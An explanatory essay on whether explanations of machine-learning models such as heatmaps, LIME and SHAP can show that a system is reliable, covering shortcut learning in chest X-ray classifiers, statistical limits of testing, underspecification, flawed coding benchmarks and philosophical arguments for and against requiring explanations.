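# Can explanations show that an AI system is reliable? How explanations are judged, and how they relate to model performance

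## Reliability, performance and explanation: the terms and the question

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produces its outputs. Most of the field deals with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A neural network, the kind of machine-learning model behind most recent systems, can contain millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell how it reached an answer just by reading them. Engineers call such a model a black box. Someone who has been refused a loan may want an explanation in order to contest the decision, and a developer may want one in order to find a bug. A more ambitious reason for wanting explanations is that they are supposed to show whether a system is reliable. That claim is hard to assess, partly because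 both "explanation" and "reliable" can mean very different things.

Suppose developers build a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collect images and diagnoses from two hospitals and train a neural network to output a score for pneumonia. When they test it on images they kept out of training, it usually scores sick patients above healthy ones. But suppose also that one hospital sees far more pneumonia than the other and prints its own marker in the corner of every film. A network that detects the marker can tell the hospitals apart, and the hospital alone predicts the diagnosis fairly well, depending on how much the two pneumonia rates differ. The good test result could therefore come from a network that has learned the signs of disease in the lungs or from one that has mostly learned to detect the marker.

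The scenario simplifies a real study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems and found that it did worse at a third. But the heatmap that highlighted a metal token on the film came from a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital.

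Reliability is a system's tendency to give correct or acceptable outputs across the conditions in which people will use it. A performance metric is a number computed from the system's outputs on test cases, such as accuracy, failure rate or sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system flags). In this example, the developers have a metric, but a doctor at a third hospital needs reliability. The two differ because of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which the developers tested the system and the data it receives in use. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in general. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

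Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a toy example to show why an ordinary test misses shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules sort such images correctly: using the shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or the location. Test images with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three rules classify them correctly. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing. It had learned to use location, and nothing in its training data indicated that shape was what mattered.

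In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, the philosophers Grote, Genin and Sullivan distinguish three kinds of reliability: accuracy on new samples from the same source, robustness when the source changes, and the reliability of the whole system of model, users and institutions. The third matters because a doctor, for example, normally weighs a model's output against other evidence before anyone acts on it. The definition above covers all three.

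### The kinds of explanation

Many explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure, run after training, produces an account of the model's behaviour. A large family of these methods, called feature attribution, scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For an X-ray, the scores form a heatmap over the image.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examines a model without using its internals. For an image, it cuts the image into patches, greys out random selections of them and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of patches to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its score.

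*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which starts from the model's average output and fills in the features of the case one at a time, measuring how much each one changes the expected output. The size of each change depends on which features were filled in earlier, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output.

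A saliency map, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) defines it, is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, so it is brightest where a tiny change to a pixel would change the score most. The map uses the gradient because the size of a weight in a linear model gives the importance of a pixel, and the gradient supplies the weights of a linear approximation to the network near one image. Such maps tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a popular variant, Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a late layer instead, combines that layer's channels into one coarse heatmap and keeps only the positive contributions, so the heatmap leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps compute different quantities, so they can disagree about the same film even when each is computed correctly.

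A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan refused at an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. For the X-ray, the explanation might be that the score would have fallen below the threshold for pneumonia if the corner of the film had been blank. Such explanations describe how the output depends on external facts, without revealing the model's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues designed them to help people understand, contest or change decisions about themselves, not to assess the system's reliability.

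An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it computes its output, such as a short scoring sheet that adds points for fever, age and a few blood values. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should design such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. However, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even a model with a simple form can be unreadable: if hundreds of features contribute significantly to a linear formula's result, no user can grasp why it gave that result, even if they can see every weight.

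An account of internal mechanisms describes what the parts of a network do and how they combine. Grote and colleagues compare the method to neuroscience because researchers experiment systematically on the network's components. Other researchers attach small classifiers called probes to successive layers to see what information each layer carries. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues used 17 probes to look for the depth at which shortcuts emerge in a chest X-ray model (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, 2026).

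Finally, language models can give reasons in plain sentences, either after the answer, when a user asks for them, or in a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. This is the most natural format for a reader. But the text is also model output, and the format doesn't guarantee that it describes the computation behind the answer.

### Where the demand for explanations came from

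People expected programs to explain their advice before today's neural networks existed. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists. MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. In the early 1980s the computer scientist William Swartout argued that such a list was not a justification, because the medical knowledge behind the rules had never been put into the code. His system XPLAIN kept a record of that knowledge, so it could show a doctor the reason for a step as well as the step itself. Expert systems could easily give an accurate account of their reasoning, because the rules they displayed were the rules they ran, but this didn't show whether the rules were good.

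Trained networks do not offer that convenience. In 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI that sought models people could understand and trust appropriately, without a large loss of performance. The same year, Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the goal was underspecified. Papers gave varied and sometimes non-overlapping reasons for wanting interpretability, and many simply asserted that their models were interpretable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. They described two common approaches to evaluation. Some researchers counted a system as interpretable because it had proved useful in an application, while others declared a whole class of models interpretable and then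 optimised within that class. Neither approach tests whether an explanation describes the model correctly.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credits both of those papers with trying to clarify the field's definition and aims, but focuses instead on its research practice. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still listed the lack of a rigorous definition accepted by the community among the open challenges.

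### Three questions that often run together

Separating three questions clears up some of the confusion: whether the system is reliable, whether the explanation is faithful (meaning that it correctly describes what the model does), and whether the explanation helps a person judge the system. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) made similar distinctions when they proposed assessing interpretations by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy to a human audience. Predictive accuracy is narrower than reliability, however, because it is a metric.

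A good answer to one of these questions does not imply a good answer to the others. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction put much of the weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This fits the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the messages and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was informative even though the classifier was poor. A dependable network can also come with a worthless heatmap. And an explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a heatmap that highlights the lungs can look right to a radiologist even if the score depends on the marker.

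Explanations help a person judge a system when they support appropriate reliance, which means following the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is different from increasing trust. Ribeiro and colleagues mention earlier findings that explanations made people more likely to accept film recommendations, but greater acceptance is good only when the recommendations are good. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* (Natarajan, Binns and colleagues, 2023) adds that trust in an explanation must be warranted separately from trust in the system. It calls on developers of each explanation method to specify the uses for which people can trust it. For example, a method that tells applicants how to get a different decision is not guaranteed to expose the model's errors.

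The phrase "reliable explanation" adds to the confusion because in the technical literature it usually refers to stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input, the model or the method's settings change slightly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines when to trust an explanation by studying the uncertainty in LIME, which draws random samples around an input and so can give different scores on different runs. Such instability is a real defect, but stability alone is easy to achieve. A method that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable and carry no information about the network. Grote and colleagues use "reliable" more broadly, and consider explanation techniques less reliable because they can be wrong, disagree with one another and be deliberately manipulated. It is clearer to call explanations faithful or stable and to keep "reliable"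 for systems.

### From explanation to reliability

The claim that explanations show reliability depends on three steps. The explanation shows what the model relies on, a person judges whether that is a sound basis for the output, and that judgement predicts how the model will do on new cases. Ribeiro and colleagues come close to stating this full argument. They argue that people usually know something about the field and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it. They add that inspecting explained predictions is a worthwhile addition to the metrics, since practitioners often overestimate accuracy from test data. In the X-ray case, the heatmap highlights the corner of the film, a radiologist knows that a printed marker is no sign of pneumonia, and she expects the network to do badly at a hospital that prints no such marker.

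The chain can break at the explanation, which may be unfaithful or may lack the means to express what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME can have both problems. If a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and if a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of image patches can convey that. Zech and colleagues found that their hospital-identifying network could identify the source of an X-ray from most individual regions of the film. Because the cue is so diffuse, a heatmap over the lungs would look much the same to the radiologist whether the network had detected pneumonia or the scanner.

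It can also fail because of the person judging the explanation. She may accept a picture because it matches her expectations, or reject a valid cue because no textbook lists it. Geirhos and colleagues note that some shortcuts are fine-grained patterns almost invisible to the human eye, so her expertise can't help her judge them. Even when a cue is visible, Grote and colleagues argue, it is often unclear outside the textbook cases of shortcut learning whether relying on a statistical relationship threatens robustness or supports it.

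Even if the explanation is faithful and the radiologist interprets it correctly, her forecast can still fail. A network that does use the lungs may make errors when a new scanner renders lung tissue differently. Conversely, a model can use the wrong feature and keep scoring well if that feature accompanies the disease everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube may generalise to other hospitals and still be of little use for patients who haven't been treated yet. An explanation of one case may also not apply to others, because LIME's formula holds only in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a representative set of predictions to explain, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

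The radiologist needs stronger evidence to approve the network than to distrust it. A few trustworthy examples of the marker affecting the score would justify distrust. Before approving the network, she needs reason to think that only disease drives the score on films she has never seen, and sensible heatmaps on twenty films are weak evidence of that.

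## What performance tests can and cannot establish

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia classifier set aside 1,000 films before training, run the finished network on them and count 80 errors, a measured error rate of 8%. If those films are a random draw from the source that will supply future films, the developers can also compute a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate, from about 6.3% to 9.7%. The 95% means that if many teams each drew their own 1,000 films from that source and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Testing four times as many films would halve the interval's width.

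This result holds however the network works, for a scoring sheet as well as a black box, which is a large part of the appeal of testing. But it depends on how the developers handle the data. Grote and colleagues stress that a team can use a test set only once. If the developers try twenty versions on the same films and keep the best, part of that version's score is luck, and the estimate of its performance is too high. They also face a trade-off, because they cannot train the network on films they hold back for testing.

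### Tests without a failure

For some errors even a rate of 1% would be intolerable. Suppose the developers worry about one especially dangerous mistake, and the network never makes it in n independent test cases. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate p may not be. A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, so the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

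(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can only rule out a death rate above 6%. For the network, 3,000 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.1%, and lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million tests. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The cases also have to be independent, so 3,000 films of 300 patients provide less evidence than 3,000 films of different patients.

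The bound depends only on the test results. A Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put all the information they have into the prior, partly because different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. The prior can therefore include what people know about a system's design or inner workings. Safety engineers worked out decades ago how much that knowledge would have to contribute.

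### Very high dependability

The main example in Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) is the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

If a system has a constant failure rate and an observer has no useful prior belief about that rate, then after t₀ hours of operation without failure, the observer should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so an even chance of surviving another billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mainly on the prior. If engineers want a median time to failure of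 a million hours and will test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe before testing that the system meets that goal.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion that year by calculating how long the test would take. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten.

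Repairing faults during testing doesn't improve reliability fast enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of one experimental program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures are found early. The remaining ones rarely cause failures, so each repair improves reliability less.

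Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could make up for the limits of testing, starting with the developers' track record. If a method has produced a sufficiently dependable system in all of n earlier projects, and the observer knew nothing beforehand about its success rate, the probability of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure in the next is still one in twelve, even on the generous assumption that the new project resembles the old ones. Mathematical proofs of correctness apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining these kinds of evidence with testing raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that even engineers who achieved such dependability would not know it until the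 product had run for a very long time. One alternative is to design the surroundings so that the software does not need to be that dependable. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

These arguments concern extreme requirements, and mostly programs that process several inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a day and a tester could run each case in a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to about 16 months. An X-ray network is closer to this case, since it can process films far faster than a hospital takes them. But each test film also needs a trustworthy diagnosis to compare with the network's answer, and obtaining three million of these is the main cost.

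An error rate of 8%, on the other hand, is easy to measure. For most classifiers, the harder problem is where the test cases come from.

### More data from the same hospital

In a simplified version of the X-ray example, a single hospital supplies the training and test films. A marker on the film matches the diagnosis in 95% of that hospital's images, perhaps because technicians use a separate machine for the sickest patients. At other hospitals, the marker matches the diagnosis in 50% of images, which is no better than chance. A network that uses only the marker is 95% accurate at the first hospital and 50% accurate elsewhere.

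With 1,000 test films from the first hospital, the confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. With 100,000, it narrows to about 94.9% to 95.1%. The larger test reduces sampling error, but it neither reveals nor reduces the 45-percentage-point gap in accuracy between the hospitals.

A second network that relies on the lungs and is right 95% of the time at every hospital would tie with the first network on the first hospital's test. The shape and location rules tied in the same way on Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons.

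### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this situation in real systems. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

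Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate that depends on how fast the disease spreads minus how fast people recover. A model with fast spread and fast recovery can therefore fit the early data as well as one with slow spread and slow recovery, yet their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

For neural networks, the researchers trained copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed or starting values, checked that their test scores were nearly the same, and then gave them harder tests. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict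 how well it would do on the pixelated ones. A larger and more accurate model showed the same pattern.

Pixelation lowered every copy's score by more than 50 points, so most of the drop was shared, and the seed explains only the differences around that low average. Those differences are still about twenty times as large as on the ordinary test. Copies with similar total scores can also give different answers. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% on the ordinary test.

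The medical results are similar, but the samples are smaller. Ten copies of a network that grades eye disease performed alike on the standard test, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training. Two of the copies had similar calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four camera types used in training, but clearly different calibration on the new one. In ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy varied across skin types, but sampling noise could account for most of that variation. Only one skin type showed a more systematic difference, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

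Their language experiment is the closest to the X-ray case because it measured a shortcut directly. They produced 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are. All of them agreed well with human ratings (correlations between 0.87 and 0.90). To measure how strongly each version associated professions with a gender, the researchers compared its similarity ratings for sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied on the stereotype much more than others, and the test scores did not show which ones.

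Evidence about a model applies only to that model. If a supplier retrains a network and reports an unchanged score, the new version may still behave differently at a hospital where the old one worked.

### Testing somewhere else

External validation, which means testing on cases from a different source, is the obvious reply, and in the X-ray example it needs few films. If the developers obtain 100 films from a second hospital, the marker-reading network will classify about 50 correctly, which gives an interval for its accuracy of roughly 40% to 60%. That is enough to reject the claim of 95% accuracy, which no number of additional films from the first hospital could have done.

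A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. The second hospital may use markers in the same way as the first, in which case the network passes again for the same bad reason. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness as the stability of one thing when another changes, within a stated range of changes and a stated tolerance. Each external test covers only the changes it happens to include, so a network that is robust to a new scanner can still fail when the mix of patients changes.

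Some changes also arise only after people start using the system, so no data set collected before deployment can contain them. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model that estimates the risk of loan defaults. It treats social groups fairly at first, but after a few months the more privileged applicants learn to game it, and others end up with higher interest rates.

Testers can use stress tests to look for particular weaknesses before they show up at another hospital. D'Amour and colleagues describe several designs. A tester can apply a known change, such as blur, to all the inputs and measure the new accuracy, or compare accuracy across subgroups. In about 50 of 1,000 films from the first hospital, the marker and the diagnosis disagree. The marker-reading network gets all 50 wrong, while the lung-reading network gets 47 or 48 right if its errors are unrelated to the marker. The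 first hospital's data were therefore enough to tell the two networks apart, but the overall score hid the difference by averaging these films with all the others.

A tester can also blank out the marker on a single film, run the film through the network again and see whether the score changes. A change can show that the network depends on the marker, without a heatmap or access to the network's internals, although the network may instead be reacting to the unnatural blank patch. Both this test and the subgroup comparison require that someone already suspects the marker.

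### Randomised trials

All the tests described so far score the network's output, but its effect on patients depends on how doctors use it. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system and compares what happens to them. Random assignment tends to even out other differences between the groups. The result also includes the effects of any mistakes doctors make when using the system.

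Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* describes a Swedish trial, published in 2023, in which researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women attending breast screening to two groups. Two human readers examined one group's scans, and one human reader with an AI system examined the other's. The first results showed similar rates of cancer detection in both groups and a significantly lower workload for the staff who used AI. A held-out test of the software could not have shown either result, because both depend on how the staff and the software work together.

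The comparison with drugs goes back to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands, provided trials show that they work. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that our limited understanding of both drugs and AI doesn't by itself make trials a suitable method for AI. Trials gained acceptance in medicine through practice, despite the gaps in theory. Ratti and Zuchowski think the analogy can suggest a research strategy but doesn't prove that the strategy will succeed. Grote and colleagues add that randomised trials of machine learning raise methodological problems that drug trials don't, and that these problems may weaken the results.

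Even a large trial is subject to the 3/n bound. If half of the 80,033 women were in the AI group and some dangerous error never occurred among them, the trial would put an upper bound of about 1 in 13,000 on its rate. The result applies to the version of the software the researchers used, at the clinics where they used it.

### When the metric is wrong

A test can use the right cases and still score them wrongly. Coding benchmarks provided a well-documented example in 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a language model receives a description of the fault and the existing code, then writes a repair. The model passes if the repaired code passes hidden tests. Developers widely used the benchmark to compare models, and the best score had reached 80.9%.

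OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working repairs. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

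The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model tended to fail. But it amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A programmer who solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, barely above the best models.

OpenAI also found errors in the other direction. All three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems, which indicates that they had seen this material in training. One of OpenAI's models solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, its reasoning trace mentioned a parameter that the problem description did not require and that was added in a later version of the software. The model had apparently learned about the parameter from published release notes.

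OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and in July published an audit of that one too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. This was possible because some tests were lax enough to accept incomplete repairs.

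OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in blaming them for its models' failures. Still, the flaws are specific enough for others to check, and the company also reported faults that made its own scores too high. Errors in the test can also distort the X-ray network's score. If radiologists mislabelled 5% of the test films, a perfect network would score 95%, and a network that had learned to repeat their mistakes could score higher.

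### Where other evidence could help

The auditors found these faults by reading the problems, the tests and the models' attempts, not by looking at scores. A reasoning trace gave them a clue that they could follow up by probing the models. An explanation could help in a similar way with the X-ray network. A heatmap that highlights the corner would give a tester who has never thought about the marker a reason to sort the films by it. The explanation wouldn't have to be very trustworthy, because testing the network on the sorted films would confirm or refute the suspicion.

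When no follow-up test is possible, as with hospitals that have supplied no films or errors too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, the explanation itself would have to justify the prediction that the network will work, which is much harder. For very rare errors, it would have to supply most of the strong prior belief in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, and they insist that such a belief must have a scientific foundation.

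## Arguments over whether a reliable system needs to be explained

Suppose the pneumonia network has passed external tests and a randomised trial. Some philosophers think doctors then have the evidence they need, and that also insisting on an explanation can harm patients. Others think doctors can't safely use an unexplained system however well it scores, or that they owe patients reasons anyway. Most of these arguments depend on at least one testable factual claim.

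### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

London's comparison between AI and drugs comes from his influential 2019 argument against requiring explanations. He starts from an ideal he traces to the ancient Greeks, that an expert gets results and can also say why the method works. Structural engineers meet this ideal because they know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand, and they can justify their design choices to non-engineers. London argues that medicine often can't meet it, because doctors know far less about the body than engineers know about bridges. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

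Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved this theory. Another mistaken theory led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy and a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

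London concludes that validation should come first, because a less accurate model misses more disease. If a scoring sheet detects 92% of pneumonia cases and an opaque network detects 95%, the sheet misses 300 more cases in every 10,000 patients with pneumonia. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the loss. In addition to a good score on held-out data, he asks for tests on several data sets, a search for the conditions in which the system fails, trials against standard care and audits after deployment. He would limit each system to the specific task for which it has been validated.

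The medical history supports only part of this argument. London's examples concern theories of why a treatment works, while a heatmap is meant to show what a model relies on. Knowing that a network is using the marker in the corner of the film can be useful even if a surgeon's theory of cancer is false. However, a radiologist has to use medical theory to judge what the heatmap highlights, and London's warning applies to that judgment. Networks are also harder to validate than aspirin because, unlike a tablet's effect, their performance can depend on which scanner a hospital uses.

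London's argument rests partly on two empirical premises, that the opaque model is more accurate and that validation predicts performance in use. The second would be doubtful if opaque systems that passed all his tests still failed in practice much more often than simple models that also passed them.

### Other ways to the same ends

People usually want interpretability because it serves some other purpose. According to Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) examines three of these purposes and argues that other methods can serve them.

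One purpose of an explanation is to justify a doctor in accepting an output. Krishnan replies that a sufficiently reliable process is enough to justify this, much as a nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. Juan Durán's computational reliabilism develops this idea for algorithms. Another purpose is to detect discrimination, which testers can do by comparing outcomes across groups. Developers can then correct biases with statistical techniques that don't require an interpretable model. The last purpose is to settle disagreements between the doctor and the system. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the system considered is enough. For example, if the network had only the film and the doctor also knows that the patient has had a fever for a week, she has a reason to give her own opinion more weight.

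Buijsman doubts the last reply because, in experiments, showing people scores for the importance of each feature has done little to improve their decisions. But a list of what the system had access to is simpler than a set of importance scores, so those experiments may not test Krishnan's suggestion.

Krishnan's argument would fail if explanations regularly exposed faults that outcome tests had missed. The marker on the X-ray is a borderline example, because outcome tests can expose a model's reliance on it, but only if someone already suspects it. Planting known faults in a model would be one way to test whether people think of the right comparisons without explanations.

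### Approximate explanations in medicine

Other critics question the quality of post-hoc explanations, which is a separate issue from whether accuracy is enough. Two 2021 papers made this case for medicine: *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, and *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic, Gerke and colleagues. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the objections and tries to answer them.

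Babic and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because the explanation method only approximates the network, and a doctor may mistake the resulting rationalisation for understanding. Ghassemi and colleagues object that even a correct account of how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output is true.

A rationalisation can mislead in the same way as an insincere reason. Suppose a manager rejects a plan for new equipment and cites the budget, but is really afraid that the change would affect his own role. The budget may be a good reason to reject the plan, but finding extra money won't change his mind. Similarly, a doctor who relies on a rationalisation of the network's output could wrongly predict its output for a different film.

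Rudin makes a more sweeping objection, arguing that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against any summary presented as reproducing the whole computation, but an explanation can be partial without being false. For example, "Blanking out the corner halves the score" could be a true statement about the network despite being much shorter than the network.

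In reply to the critics, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring point out that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgements, yet other people rely on those reasons. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring judge an explanation by whether it gives users a working understanding of the system, and they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Buijsman cites the same experiment among those in which explanations did little or nothing to improve people's reliance and performance. Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone may get better at predicting a model's output without getting better at using the model.

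The comparison with human experts is a fair answer to anyone who accepts a colleague's reasons but rejects a heatmap merely because it is approximate. It doesn't show that either is a good guide to reliability. To be a guide to reliability, a working understanding would have to include the system's mistakes. A doctor might learn that the score rises with cloudiness in the lower lung and predict the score well on most films, yet not foresee which films the network will get wrong. Researchers could test this by asking doctors to predict the network's errors on films from another hospital, with and without explanations. If the explanations made no difference, the defence would still hold for ordinary use but wouldn't support the claim about reliability.

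### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Rudin proposes using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, so that the explanation is the computation itself and can't misdescribe it. This removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but other risks remain. If a scoring sheet adds two points for the hospital's marker, a doctor can see that rule but still has to realise that the marker is a bad basis for a diagnosis. A sheet with only sensible items can also fail on patients unlike those in the training data.

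Interpretability is usually thought to reduce accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes DARPA's 2016 programme announcement, which claimed an inherent tension between a model's predictive accuracy and its explainability. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. She argues that simple classifiers can do about as well as deep networks when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and blood values, and developers have prepared them properly. Developers who can interpret their results can also process the data better in the next round, so interpretability may even improve accuracy.

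Logic alone does little to settle whether a scoring sheet can be as accurate as a more complex model. Scoring sheets are one kind of model, so the best possible sheet can't be more accurate than the best possible model of any kind. But the two could be equally accurate, and training on limited data doesn't generally produce the best possible model. D'Amour and colleagues found that one training procedure can return many models with nearly equal scores. This makes it a little more plausible that a simple model could match them, but the neural networks they compared were all complex.

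Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. Rudin and Radin (2019) point to interpretable models that performed comparably to black boxes in healthcare and other fields, and to image networks that gained interpretability without a significant loss of accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, however, report that restricting a model's size or form has often made it less accurate. One of the works they cite for this is a 2015 study of pneumonia risk by Caruana and colleagues, which they also list among the studies that support Rudin. The study is known for a model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, which London reads as correct given the extra care they received.

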